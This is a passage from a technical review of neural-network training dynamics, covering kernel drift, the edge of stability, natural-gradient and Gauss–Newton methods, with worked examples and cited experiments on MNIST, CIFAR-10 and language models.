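Other studies found that the kernel kept changing. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, trained fully connected networks of three and four layers with Adam and cross-entropy on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They tracked the trace of the kernel, which equals both the sum of its eigenvalues and the sum of the squared gradient lengths of all the outputs. The trace rose continuously until the test loss reached its minimum. In the experiments that varied the width, after an initial phase, the trace grew by a roughly constant amount each time the training loss fell by a given factor.

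They also measured how the drift depends on width, using a small, fixed training set and averaging over 20 runs. The relative growth of the trace during training fell roughly as the width to the power −0.8 in the three-layer networks and −0.7 in the four-layer ones, so a network ten times as wide drifted a fifth or a sixth as much. The effective rank, the number of dominant eigenvectors of the kernel, rose with width and then levelled off. Nikolaou and colleagues took the width at which these trends began (about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10) to be the largest that supports feature learning.

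The feed-forward layers of large language models are more than ten times wider than this (14,336 units in Mistral-7B, for example), but this does not show that such models are in the kernel regime. The networks in the experiment had no attention layers and were trained on little data, and in a separate experiment with a small network, more data made the trace grow faster. The threshold was also less clear for the three-layer network on CIFAR-10, where the effective rank levelled off at a smaller width than the one at which the drift began to decline.

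In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) observed changes in the kernel after a network had already fitted its training data. The task was addition modulo 29, in which sums wrap around after 28. The network had one hidden layer of 512 units and trained on 70 per cent of the 841 possible pairs. It reached perfect training accuracy early but failed on unseen pairs until it improved suddenly between epochs 75 and 100. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

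The trained network is known to solve the task with sines and cosines of the two inputs and of their sum. Lin compared these waves with the kernel's eigenvectors, which fell into two groups of 56. The first group matched the waves of the separate inputs before training. The second matched the waves of the sum only weakly at first, but the match improved throughout training, fastest around the start of the sudden improvement. By the end, the second group's match scored 26.5 out of a possible 28, compared with 1.8 for random vectors. A one-layer transformer trained on half of the pairs showed a similar change around its jump in accuracy.

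Differences between the set-ups explain much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tracked the kernel against epochs, while Nikolaou and colleagues tracked it against the training loss. Late in training, each epoch reduces the loss only slightly, so a kernel that grows steadily as the loss falls can appear almost constant from one epoch to the next.

The measurements also differ in what they can detect. A ten-by-ten matrix has only ten eigenvectors, and the distance Zhang and colleagues used depends mostly on the largest entries. A rotation among smaller eigenvectors over hundreds of examples, like the one Lin found, could leave that distance almost unchanged.

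The learning-rate schedule is a less complete explanation. Zhang and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve to a hundredth of its peak, which would slow any drift near the end of training. But the kernel had already settled by epoch 219, when the rate was still about 87 per cent of its peak, so the schedule cannot explain why it settled that early. The task may matter more, because image reconstruction may not involve the late change seen in modular addition, where the network replaces one solution with another after it has fitted the training data.

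### The edge of stability

The learning rate has a particularly strong effect on the kernel under full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from the whole training set. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. With a fixed learning rate η, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered around that value, which is 200 for η = 0.01.

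For the squared loss averaged over n examples, the sharpness is nearly equal to the largest kernel eigenvalue divided by n. The threshold is therefore the same as the stability limit for a fixed kernel, where the largest eigenvalue determines which learning rates are usable. At the edge of stability, the learning rate instead determines how large that eigenvalue can become. The loss still falls over the long run, with spikes along the way.

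Jiang and colleagues studied what happens to the kernel's eigenvectors in this phase. They measured the kernel-target alignment,

yᵀ K y / (‖y‖² ‖K‖_F)

where y is the vector of targets and ‖K‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The alignment equals 1 if K is a multiple of y yᵀ, in which case gradient descent moves the outputs only along the target vector. A higher alignment means that more of the target lies along directions that gradient descent learns quickly.

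They trained a four-layer network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using several learning rates from the same starting weights and stopping at roughly the same loss. Larger learning rates gave higher alignment. Alignment rose mostly while the sharpness was falling. In one 48-step stretch at η = 0.1, it rose by a total of 0.057 over the 12 steps in which the sharpness fell and dropped by 0.015 over the 36 steps in which the sharpness rose. A small vision transformer trained on the same images showed the same pattern, with alignment rising in a staircase shape.

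To test whether falling sharpness causes the increase in alignment, they used a central flow, a smooth path that averages out the oscillations of gradient descent but keeps their effect as a penalty on sharpness. At several points along the path, they removed the penalty and continued with ordinary gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. Alignment was lower on the paths without the penalty. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone because each pair of paths starts from the same weights and differs only in the penalty.

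Their theorem covers a much simpler model, a two-layer linear network with one output, W₂W₁x, trained by full-batch gradient descent on the squared loss. Small starting weights push such a network towards a state in which a single number c and a vector v describe everything relevant. The outputs are then f = c v, and the kernel is

K = c² XᵀX + v vᵀ

where each column of X is one training input. The sharpness is approximately λ₁c²/n, where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX.

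While the sharpness is below 2/η, both c² and ‖v‖² grow. Once it passes 2/η, the error along the top eigenvector of XᵀX changes sign at every step and grows until it is large enough to make c² shrink. The sharpness then falls back below the threshold and the oscillation dies down. As the sharpness falls, ‖v‖² keeps growing as long as the sharpness is sufficiently above 2/η. This growth comes from a term proportional to η², which gradient flow lacks and which earlier analyses usually dropped.

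Jiang and colleagues prove that, after a large enough overshoot, ‖v‖²/c² is higher at the end of the fall than at the start, and that v points almost exactly along the targets at both times. The part of the kernel along the targets therefore gains weight relative to XᵀX, and the targets tend to align with eigenvectors with higher-ranked eigenvalues.

The proof assumes that the weights have the simple form. It also assumes that the inputs have a few dominant eigenvalues with the rest nearly equal, that the targets are a linear function of the inputs, and that the learning rate scales with n in a particular way. Only one direction may become unstable, and the loss after a spike must be no higher than before it. Jiang and colleagues extend part of the analysis to two-layer ReLU networks, but for deeper nonlinear networks the evidence is experimental.

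### Linearising every step separately

A changing kernel does not rule out a linear description of training if each step has its own linearisation. Jeffares and colleagues start from the fact that a trained network's output equals its starting output plus the sum of the changes made by all the steps. They replace each change with its first-order approximation:

f_T(x) ≈ f_0(x) + Σ_t J_{t−1}(x) Δθ_t

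where the sum runs over the T steps, J_{t−1}(x) is the row of slopes for input x just before step t, and Δθ_t is the weight change in that step. They call this the telescoping model. The single linearisation of the kernel regime instead uses the starting slopes, J_0(x), for the whole run.

In the product network, moving the weights from (1, 1) to (√2, √2) raises the output from 1 to 2. A linear estimate using the slopes at the starting weights gives 1.83. Splitting the move into ten equal steps and recomputing the slopes at each step gives 1.98, and a hundred steps give 1.998. The remaining error is the sum of the second-order terms from each step, which shrinks as the steps get shorter.

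Jeffares and colleagues tested the telescoping approximation on a three-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s. They compared the approximate and true outputs on 1,000 test images over 5,000 steps. At small learning rates the telescoping error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than the error of the single linearisation. The telescoping model's test accuracy was visually indistinguishable from the network's, while the accuracy of the single linearisation deviated substantially from it later in training. Honarvar found the same contrast between an updated and a fixed Jacobian when reconstructing a sine curve.

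The telescoping model's accuracy depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. Adam rescales its updates, which makes them larger at a given learning rate, so it needs a smaller learning rate than plain gradient descent for the same accuracy. In a grokking experiment with unusually large starting weights, Jeffares and colleagues had to cut the learning rate tenfold and raise it gradually over the first 100 steps. The smaller rate also made the grokking less pronounced. The model is thus least reliable at the large learning rates where second-order effects matter most, including those at the edge of stability.

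It also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the gradient of the output for every training and test example at every step. Jeffares and colleagues offer it as a tool for analysing training, not as a way to train.

For plain gradient descent, each term of the sum is a kernel step that uses the kernel at that point in training. Other optimisers change these terms. Momentum, for example, replaces the current gradient with a weighted average of current and past gradients. With the common setting β = 0.9, a gradient from ten steps earlier still has 35 per cent of the weight of the current one. An old error on training example i therefore affects the output at x through the dot product of the output's current gradient at x and its old gradient at example i.

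If the gradients stay constant, this dot product is the ordinary kernel entry, and momentum averages past errors in function space just as it averages past gradients in parameter space. If the gradients drift, the dot product can have the opposite sign to the kernel entry from the earlier step. Momentum then partly undoes the change that the old error caused.

Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, reduces how much the starting weights and the training examples from earlier steps contribute to the outputs. Momentum's reuse of past errors can offset the reduction in the earlier examples' contributions, because the two enter the sum with opposite signs. When it does, weight decay acts mainly by shrinking the contribution of the starting weights.

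## Natural gradient: choosing the step by its effect on predictions

Gradient descent lowers the loss fastest for a given distance moved by the weights, but that distance is a poor guide to how much the outputs change. In *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (1998), Shun-ichi Amari instead looked for the step that lowers the loss most for a given change in the model's predictions, and called its direction the natural gradient.

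### Measuring the change in predictions

Amari treats a model's output as a probability distribution over possible targets. A classifier outputs such a distribution directly. For the squared loss, the output f can serve as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, because the negative log density of a target y is then ½(f − y)² plus a constant.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q:

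KL(p‖q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If a two-class prediction moves from 50 to 60 per cent, the divergence of the new prediction from the old is 0.020. A move from 89 to 99 per cent gives 0.081, four times as much, because it cuts the other class's probability from 11 to 1 per cent. Swapping the old and new predictions gives 0.169 in the second case, so KL divergence is not a true distance. For small changes, though, both directions give the same value to leading order.

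For two normal distributions with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Its sum over the training inputs is ½‖Δf‖², so for the squared loss, Amari's problem is to lower the loss as much as possible for a given distance moved in function space.

### The Fisher matrix and the steepest step

The KL divergence between the new and old predictions is zero when Δθ = 0 and cannot go below zero, so its expansion has no first-order term. As Yang and Amari, in *The Efficiency and The Robustness of Natural Gradient Descent Learning Rule*, write it, the leading term is quadratic:

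KL ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which has one row and one column per parameter. For the squared loss, putting Δf ≈ J Δθ into ½‖Δf‖² gives F = JᵀJ. The general definition is

F = Σ_x E[g gᵀ], with g = ∇ log p(y|x)

where the sum runs over the inputs and the average E runs over labels y drawn from the model's own predictions.

The best small step minimises ∇Lᵀ Δθ, the first-order change in the loss, while ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ stays equal to a small budget ε. At the minimum, the slopes of the two expressions must be proportional, so ∇L = −λ F Δθ for some positive number λ. Solving for the step and writing η for 1/λ gives the natural-gradient update:

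Δθ = −η F⁻¹ ∇L

Keeping the KL divergence of each update fixed would make η vary from step to step. Most implementations set η directly, though some reinforcement-learning methods enforce a KL limit.

Amari's *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* derives the same rule for any measure of small distances between parameter settings, with F replaced by the matrix that defines the distance. The argument for using the Fisher matrix F in particular is that it is the only invariant choice in information geometry, the study of distances between probability distributions.

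### Why the parameterisation drops out

Suppose a model has one weight θ, and its output on its single training input is θ. The weight is 1 and the target is 2, so r = −1, and gradient descent raises the output by η. If we instead write the weight as γ², with γ = 1, the model can represent the same functions near this point, but the slope of the output with respect to γ is 2. Gradient descent then raises γ by 2η and the output by about 4η. The natural gradient method divides the gradient by F = 4, so it raises γ by η/2 and the output by about η, just as it does when θ is the parameter.

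The cancellation is general. Suppose a smooth, invertible map converts new parameters γ into θ, and let Z be the matrix of its slopes. The gradient with respect to γ is Zᵀ∇L and the Fisher matrix is ZᵀFZ, so the natural-gradient step is

Δγ = −η (ZᵀFZ)⁻¹ Zᵀ∇L = −η Z⁻¹ F⁻¹ ∇L

Multiplying by Z converts this back to −η F⁻¹∇L, the step in the original parameters.

The conversion Δθ ≈ Z Δγ is only a first-order approximation, so the invariance is exact only for infinitesimal steps, as *Approximation and learning with compositional tensor trains* (2025) points out. The two versions of the one-weight model output 1.01 and 1.010025 at η = 0.01, and 2 and 2.25 at η = 1. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) bounds the discrepancy in terms of the curvature of the map from γ to θ, which is zero if the map is linear.

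Martens also shows that the invariance still holds if the Fisher matrix F is replaced by any matrix of the form JᵀAJ, where A is an invertible matrix acting on the outputs. It generally does not hold for the Hessian.

### When the Fisher matrix is also a curvature

The KL argument identifies the best direction only for a vanishingly short step. Martens points out that it gives no reason to expect more progress than gradient descent over a step of practical length. It also doesn't determine how long the step should be. Martens instead justifies the natural gradient by treating F as an approximation to the curvature of the loss.

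The generalised Gauss–Newton matrix (GGN) is JᵀHJ, where H contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. It gives a quadratic approximation to the loss,

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇Lᵀ Δθ + ½ Δθᵀ (JᵀHJ) Δθ

whose lowest point is at Δθ = −(JᵀHJ)⁻¹∇L. If F equals the GGN, this is the natural-gradient step with η = 1, so the step has a definite length as well as a direction.

The Fisher matrix can also be written as JᵀF_out J, where F_out is the Fisher matrix of the predicted distribution with respect to the outputs. Martens shows that F_out equals H if the loss is the negative log-probability of the target and the predicted distribution belongs to an exponential family with the network's outputs as its natural parameters. These conditions hold for the squared loss, where H is the identity, and for cross-entropy with the raw scores as outputs, where H is diag(p) − p pᵀ for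 each example. In these cases H can depend on the model's prediction but not on the label, so averaging over labels leaves H unchanged.

The equality can fail if the outputs are defined differently. If a network outputs the mean and log-variance of a normal distribution, the loss is not convex in the outputs. The GGN is then undefined, because its definition requires a convex loss, but the Fisher matrix still exists. For classification, the equality also fails if we count the conversion from scores to probabilities as part of the network instead of the loss.

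### The empirical Fisher

Many programs replace F with the empirical Fisher, which is easier to compute. It is the sum of g gᵀ over the training examples, with each g evaluated at the training label. Despite its name, it is not a sample estimate of F, which would need labels drawn from the model's predictions. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) showed in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that this substitution can badly distort the update.

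For the squared loss, the empirical Fisher is Jᵀ diag(r²) J, so it weights each example by its squared error. In the two-parameter example, with r = (3, 1), preconditioning with its inverse divides each residual by its own square. To first order, the outputs then change by

Δf = −η (1/3, 1)

The first example has three times the error of the second but receives a third of the correction. A learning rate of η = 9 would bring the first output to its target, but it would move the second output by 9 when it needs to move by 1.

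The empirical Fisher also gives updates of the wrong size near a solution. Martens gives a model with one weight θ and loss ½θ², for which F is 1 and the empirical Fisher is θ². A natural-gradient step multiplies θ by 1 − η. A step with the empirical Fisher subtracts η/θ, so at η = 0.1 it moves a weight of 0.1 to −0.9, nine times as far from the minimum.

Kunstner and colleagues compared the Fisher and the empirical Fisher on small linear problems, with damping. The empirical Fisher worked well on one classification dataset, a1a. On another, BreastCancer, its steps had the right direction, but their size led to poor performance. On the Boston regression data, the two preconditioned updates pointed in almost opposite directions at some stages.

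People usually defend the empirical Fisher by arguing that it converges to F when the model fits the data well. According to Kunstner and colleagues, this requires a model that can represent the true distribution of labels and enough data to identify it. Large networks often fit their training labels almost perfectly instead of matching that distribution. The individual gradients, and therefore the empirical Fisher, then approach zero, while F generally does not.

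The empirical Fisher does not save much computation either. Drawing one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation. Optimisers based on the empirical Fisher nevertheless work in practice. The best known is Adam, which uses the square root of a diagonal version. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that these optimisers may adapt to noise in the gradient instead of curvature.

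### The update with more parameters than outputs

When there are more parameters than outputs, F has no inverse, because steps in many parameter directions produce no KL divergence. Martens therefore chooses the shortest of the steps that minimise the quadratic approximation. *Natural gradient descent with momentum* (2026) applies the same rule with other measures of distance in function space.

For the squared loss, the update follows in three lines if the rows of J are linearly independent. The desired output change is −η r, so the step must satisfy J Δθ = −η r. The shortest solution has no component in the null space of J, so it has the form Δθ = Jᵀc for some vector c. Then J Jᵀ c = −η r, which gives c, and therefore

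Δθ = −η Jᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ r

Multiplying by J gives the effect on the outputs:

Δf ≈ −η J Jᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ r = −η r

Every part of the error shrinks by the same fraction, regardless of the kernel's eigenvalues. The update inverts the kernel K = J Jᵀ instead of F, which takes much less computation when there are few outputs. With 1,000 single-output examples and a million parameters, K has a million entries and F has a trillion.

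In the two-parameter example, J is square and invertible, and η = 1 gives

Δθ = −J⁻¹ r = (−6, 4)

This step removes the whole error, whereas the first gradient-descent step at η = 0.25 moved the weights by (−1.05, −0.95) and left a loss of 0.98. The natural-gradient step moves the weights about five times as far (7.2 against 1.4) but the outputs a similar distance (3.16 against 2.83). Its advantage comes from the direction in which it moves the outputs. If it moved them only 2.83, straight towards the targets, the remaining loss would be 0.056, about a seventeenth of what gradient descent leaves after moving them the same distance.

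The product network aw has two parameters and one output, so its Fisher matrix is singular at every setting. With a target of 2, the natural gradient initially raises the output at a rate of 1 from both (1, 1) and (2, ½), whereas gradient descent's rates differed. A full step with η = 1 reaches 2.25 from (1, 1) and 2.06 from (2, ½). The linear approximation predicts 2 in both cases. The errors differ because the choice among steps with the same linearised effect on the output still depends on weight distance.

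### What the theorems guarantee

The linear model in the example reaches zero loss in one step because J is constant. Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, gave conditions under which a nonlinear network behaves in nearly the same way. They consider a network with one output, trained on the squared loss with the pseudo-inverse update, using the whole training set at every step.

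The first condition is that the rows of J are linearly independent at the starting weights. To first order, some change in the weights can then produce any given change in the outputs, and the gradient with respect to the weights is zero only if every residual is zero.

The second condition is that J stays nearly constant near the starting weights. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of the starting kernel and r₀ the starting residual. For all weights within a distance of 3‖r₀‖/√λ_min from the starting weights, the change in J must have a spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector) of at most (C/3)√λ_min, for some constant C below ½. Since √λ_min is the smallest singular value of the starting J, the change must be less than a sixth of that value.

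Under these conditions, with a learning rate of at most (1 − 2C)/(1 + C)², the theorem states that after k steps

‖r_k‖² ≤ (1 − η)ᵏ ‖r₀‖²

For C = 0.1, the largest allowed learning rate is about 0.66, and at that rate the squared error falls by a factor of at least 50,000 in ten steps. The kernel's eigenvalues do not affect the convergence rate, but a smaller λ_min makes the conditions stricter, because J must stay nearly constant over a wider region and is allowed to change less there.

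The second condition is strict. In the product network at (1, 1) with a target of 2, J can change by 2.12 within the specified distance, but the condition allows less than 0.24. The theorem therefore does not cover this case, although the natural gradient still works, and its second step brings the output from 2.25 to 2.007. The scaled version of the network from the previous section, α(aw − 1) with a target of 1, satisfies the condition once α exceeds 9. The theorem therefore describes networks in or near the kernel regime.

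Zhang, Martens and Grosse proved that both conditions hold with high probability for a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network in which only the first layer trains. The inputs must have unit length, and no two may be parallel. The required width grows as n⁴, where n is the number of examples, and is larger when the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel is smaller. With 1,000 examples, n⁴ is a trillion, so the theorem has little direct application to networks of ordinary size. The largest learning rate it allows does not shrink with n, whereas the corresponding bounds for gradient descent require a rate of order 1/n.

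At infinite width, C can be taken as zero and the learning rate as 1, which gives convergence in one step. Karakida and Osawa obtained the same result for deep networks under an isotropic condition. They also proved that natural gradient and gradient descent reach the same final function in the infinite-width limit, so the natural gradient changes only how quickly training gets there.

Zhang, Martens and Grosse also plotted how the outputs of randomly initialised networks with two hidden layers moved during one natural-gradient step, as the step length varied from 0 to 1. The networks were trained on handwritten 4s and 9s from MNIST. With 6,000 units per layer, the outputs closely followed the direct path to the targets. They contrasted this with networks of 100 units per layer, where J can change more during the step.

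### When outputs outnumber parameters

These theorems need at least as many parameters as outputs, and language models usually have fewer during pretraining. A language model outputs one score per vocabulary entry at every position in the text. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs*, trained models with 45 million and 150 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 32,000, the size in the original LLaMA models, one sequence would have about 33 million outputs. Two sequences would have more outputs than the smaller model has parameters, and 32 would have over a billion. A model with trillions of parameters can have more parameters than outputs on one batch, but not on a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

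The tangent space cannot have more dimensions than there are parameters. For the 45-million-parameter model and 32 sequences, it therefore has at most 4.3 per cent of the dimensions of function space, and most output changes are out of reach. The natural gradient then produces the closest reachable change. For the squared loss, with linearly independent columns in J,

Δf ≈ −η J (JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀ r

which is −η times the projection of r onto the tangent space. Best McKay and colleagues prove the corresponding result for other strictly convex losses, where the curvature of the loss determines which reachable change counts as closest. Martens reads the same fact as a least-squares problem. Each example has its own preferred output change, and the natural gradient chooses the one weight change that best fits them all.

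Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight θ and has a residual of (3, 1) on training inputs 1 and 2. J is the column (1, 2), and JᵀJ and Jᵀr are both 5. With η = 1, the weight changes by −1 and the outputs by (−1, −2), leaving a residual of (2, −1). The loss falls from 5 to 2.5. The error on the second example overshoots zero because any weight change that corrects the first example changes the second output twice as much. The remaining residual is perpendicular to the tangent space, so the gradient is zero and training stops.

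In a neural network, the tangent space rotates as the weights move, so error that lies outside it at one step may be reducible at a later one. But once the natural gradient has removed the error within the tangent space, further progress depends on how the Jacobian J changes, which the formula for a single step does not describe.

The size of the matrices is also a practical obstacle. For 45 million parameters, F has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, and the kernel for 32 sequences is larger still. Abreu and colleagues avoided storing either matrix by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the Jacobian and solving for the step approximately, with Muon as the inner optimiser. Layer-by-layer approximations such as K-FAC need less memory and computation but discard some of the information in F.

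### Damping and minibatch noise

Exact natural-gradient steps can be far too long. Suppose both weights in the product network aw are 0.1, so that the output is 0.01, and the target is 2. The kernel is 0.02, so the full step raises each weight by 9.95. The linear approximation predicts an output of 2, but the actual output is 101.

The standard remedy is damping, which replaces F with F + ρI for some positive number ρ. In the squared-loss case, the part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ_i then shrinks by the fraction

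η λ_i / (λ_i + ρ)

in one step. Directions with eigenvalues well above ρ behave as in natural gradient, and those well below it behave as in gradient descent with a learning rate of η/ρ. In the two-parameter example, the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.04. With η = 1 and ρ = 0.04, one step removes 99 per cent of the shared error and half of the contrasting error. With ρ = 1, it removes 80 per cent and 4 per cent. Damping therefore brings back part of the imbalance that the natural gradient removes. As ρ approaches zero, Karakida and Osawa note, the damped step becomes the pseudo-inverse step.

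A smaller η also shortens the step, but by the same factor in every direction, including those in which the full step was reasonable. Martens reports that damped updates applied at full length made much more progress than undamped updates rescaled to their best length. Abreu and colleagues instead chose each step's length with a line search, which tries several lengths and keeps the best, and found the line search essential for stable training.

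Noise also limits the benefit, because with enough parameters a full step fits every target in the current batch, including any errors in the labels. In the two-parameter example, an error of (0.1, 0.1) in the targets shifts the fitted weights by only (0.05, 0.05), but an error of (0.1, −0.1) shifts them by (0.5, −0.5), which changes the prediction for the new input (1, 0) from −6 to −5.5. Gradient descent would take hundreds of steps to fit most of the second error, while the natural gradient fits it in one.

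Early theory emphasised how well natural gradient handles noise. Amari proved that if the model can represent the true distribution and the learning rate falls as 1/t, processing examples one at a time with the natural gradient is asymptotically as accurate as the best method that uses all the examples at once. Yang and Amari tested a network with seven weights at three noise levels. Natural gradient reached the theoretical lower limit on the error at all three, while gradient descent reached it only at the level for which they had tuned the learning-rate schedules.

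Martens found that this asymptotic advantage disappears if gradient descent averages its weights over the steps. For a convex quadratic loss with noisy gradients, the error from noise then falls at the same rate, in proportion to 1/k after k steps, whichever preconditioner the optimiser uses. A good preconditioner reduces only the error left over from the starting point, which can be large when the loss is badly conditioned. The natural gradient should therefore help most early in training or with batches large enough to make the noise small. Abreu and colleagues accordingly used extremely large batches when they counted how many steps each optimiser needed.

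## Gauss–Newton and Newton steps compared in function space

For the two usual losses, the natural-gradient step is also the Gauss–Newton step, which uses the GGN as the curvature of the loss. Newton's method uses the Hessian, the full matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the GGN plus a term that comes from the network's own second derivatives. Gauss–Newton usually trains neural networks better than Newton's method does, even though it leaves out this term. Best McKay and colleagues explain why by comparing how the two steps change the network's outputs.

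### The curvature that the GGN omits

Differentiating ∇L = Jᵀ ∇_f L a second time, with the product rule, gives

∇²L = Jᵀ H J + Σ_i (∇_f L)_i ∇²f_i

The first term is the GGN. The second is the model's curvature, which sums the second-derivative matrices of the outputs, each weighted by the slope of the loss with respect to that output. This second term is zero for a linear model and, under the squared loss, when the network fits every target exactly.

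Newton's step, −(∇²L)⁻¹ ∇L, leads to the point where the second-order approximation of the loss has zero slope. Gauss–Newton replaces the Hessian ∇²L with the GGN. Abreu and colleagues, who used the GGN for language models, cite studies from 2010 and 2012 in which it optimised better than the full Hessian. Textbooks, however, usually derive it by dropping the Hessian's second term, and so present it as an approximation that takes less computation and happens to have no negative eigenvalues.

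The product network aw shows how the second term can make a step worse. With both weights at 1 and a target of 2, every entry of JᵀJ is 1. The second term adds −1 to the two off-diagonal entries, so the Hessian is the identity. Newton's step raises each weight by 1, which takes the output from 1 to 4 and the loss from 0.5 to 2. The Gauss–Newton step raises each weight by 0.5, which takes the output to 2.25.

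If both weights are 0.1, the Gauss–Newton step points the right way but is far too long, as we saw in the discussion of damping. Newton's step lowers each weight by 0.101, almost to zero. The point where both weights are zero is a saddle point, because the gradient there is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Newton's method solves for a point where the gradient is zero, which can be a saddle point as well as a minimum.

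### Two projections onto the tangent space

Best McKay and colleagues start by rewriting the Gauss–Newton step. Let A = H^½ J, so that the GGN is AᵀA and the gradient is Aᵀ H^(−½) ∇_f L. Since (AᵀA)⁺Aᵀ = A⁺, the step is

Δθ = −η A⁺ H^(−½) ∇_f L

Multiplying by J, which equals H^(−½) A, gives the change in the outputs:

Δf ≈ −η H^(−½) (A A⁺) H^(−½) ∇_f L

The matrix A A⁺ projects orthogonally onto the column space of A, so its eigenvalues are 0 or 1 whatever the singular values of A. If the rows of J are linearly independent, A A⁺ is the identity and the change is −η H⁻¹ ∇_f L, which is Newton's step for the loss as a function of the outputs. Otherwise, the GGN step produces the reachable change closest to that one, with H defining the distance. Gauss–Newton is thus Newton's method in function space, where the loss is convex, with the step projected onto the tangent space.

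Best McKay and colleagues also study a Jacobian-only variant, which uses JᵀJ as the curvature matrix for every loss. The same calculation without H gives

Δf ≈ −η J J⁺ ∇_f L

The Gauss–Newton step projects the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs onto the tangent space, using Euclidean distance, which amounts to gradient descent in function space.

Both results are special cases of an earlier theorem by Müller and Zeinhofer (2024), in *Position*, a paper on machine learning for scientific problems. They begin with a function-space step equal to the loss gradient multiplied by −T⁻¹, where T is any symmetric matrix or operator with positive eigenvalues. They prove that the corresponding weight update changes the function by the projection of that step onto the tangent space, plus an error that shrinks with the square of the step length. Setting T = H gives the GGN step, and T =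 I gives the Jacobian-only step.

Newton's method in the weights generally has no such form. Its kernel is J (∇²L)⁻¹ Jᵀ, and the model's curvature prevents the singular values of J from cancelling. Best McKay and colleagues use the term "error whitening" for methods that replace J Jᵀ in the equation for how the residual changes with an operator that cancels those singular values. The term follows gradient whitening, which rescales gradients in parameter space until their components are uncorrelated and equally large.

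### How the residual shrinks under each loss

Once the singular values cancel, only the loss determines how the residual changes. Best McKay and colleagues derive the equations in the limit of very small steps, assuming that the rows of J are linearly independent. Here τ is the sum of the learning rates so far, and r₀ in the table is the initial residual.

| Loss | Jacobian-only step | GGN step |
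|---|---|---|
| Squared, ½r² | dr/dτ = −r, so r = r₀ e^(−τ) | the same |
| Quartic, ¼r⁴ | dr/dτ = −r³, so r = r₀/√(1 + 2r₀²τ) | dr/dτ = −r/3, so r = r₀ e^(−τ/3) |
| Log-cosh, log cosh r | dr/dτ = −tanh r, so sinh r = sinh(r₀) e^(−τ) | dr/dτ = −sinh r cosh r, so tanh r = tanh(r₀) e^(−τ) |
| Cross-entropy | dr/dτ = −H r, where H depends on r | dr/dτ = −r, so r = r₀ e^(−τ) |

The two variants coincide for the squared loss because its curvature H is the identity. For the quartic loss, the gradient in the outputs is r³ and the curvature is 3r². The GGN step divides the gradient by the curvature, which leaves r/3, while the Jacobian-only step uses r³ directly. With a residual of (3, 1), the GGN step changes the outputs in the direction −(3, 1), straight towards the targets. The Jacobian-only step changes them in the direction −(27, 1), so a step that removes the first error entirely removes only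 a ninth of the second.

Small residuals are the bigger problem for the Jacobian-only step. It takes τ = 49.5 to reduce a residual of 1 tenfold and τ = 4,950 to reduce a residual of 0.1 tenfold, whereas the GGN step reduces any residual tenfold in τ = 6.9.

For cross-entropy, the residual changes by H times the change in the raw scores, as we saw for gradient descent. The GGN step divides by H, which cancels this factor, so the residual changes by −r. The Jacobian-only step does not cancel it, so learning still slows on confident examples.

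The GGN's advantage here may require very large changes in the raw scores. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 1 per cent. The nonzero eigenvalue of H is then 0.0198, and a GGN step with η = 1 would raise the correct raw score by 50 and lower the other by 50. Changing each score by 4.6 would be enough to make the network 99 per cent confident in the correct label. The equation dr/dτ = −r is exact for infinitesimal steps, but a step of ordinary length can go far beyond the region where it holds.

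### Regression with a quartic loss

Best McKay and colleagues first trained a six-layer network with 12,951 parameters to reproduce sin(2πx) sin(2πy) + sin(7πx) sin(7πy) on the unit square, using a grid of 2,500 training points. They compared the GGN, the Jacobian-only variant, Newton's method, Adam and Muon, with ten random seeds each. The first three ran for about 7,000 steps, and Adam and Muon for about 200,000.

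Every method's next update was computed from the same two sets of weights, both taken from one Muon run, so that the directions could be compared fairly. The table gives the cosine similarity between each method's change to the outputs and the change that would move them straight to the targets, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction.

| Update | Quartic loss 1.2 × 10⁻² | Quartic loss 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
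|---|---|---|
| GGN | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jacobian-only | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Newton | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| Muon | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Gradient descent | 0.14 | 0.90 |

The Jacobian-only update aligned with the loss gradient instead, as the theory predicts, with similarities of 0.92 and 1.00. The similarity between the GGN and Newton directions rose from 0.31 to 0.90 because the Hessian term containing the model's second derivatives shrinks as the residuals do.

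The last column also shows that cosine similarity can be a poor measure of progress. In the two-parameter example, the first gradient-descent step has a similarity of 0.90 with the ideal correction, yet it leaves 99 per cent of the contrasting error. Errors along slow directions can make up a small share of the residual's length and still take most of the training time to remove.

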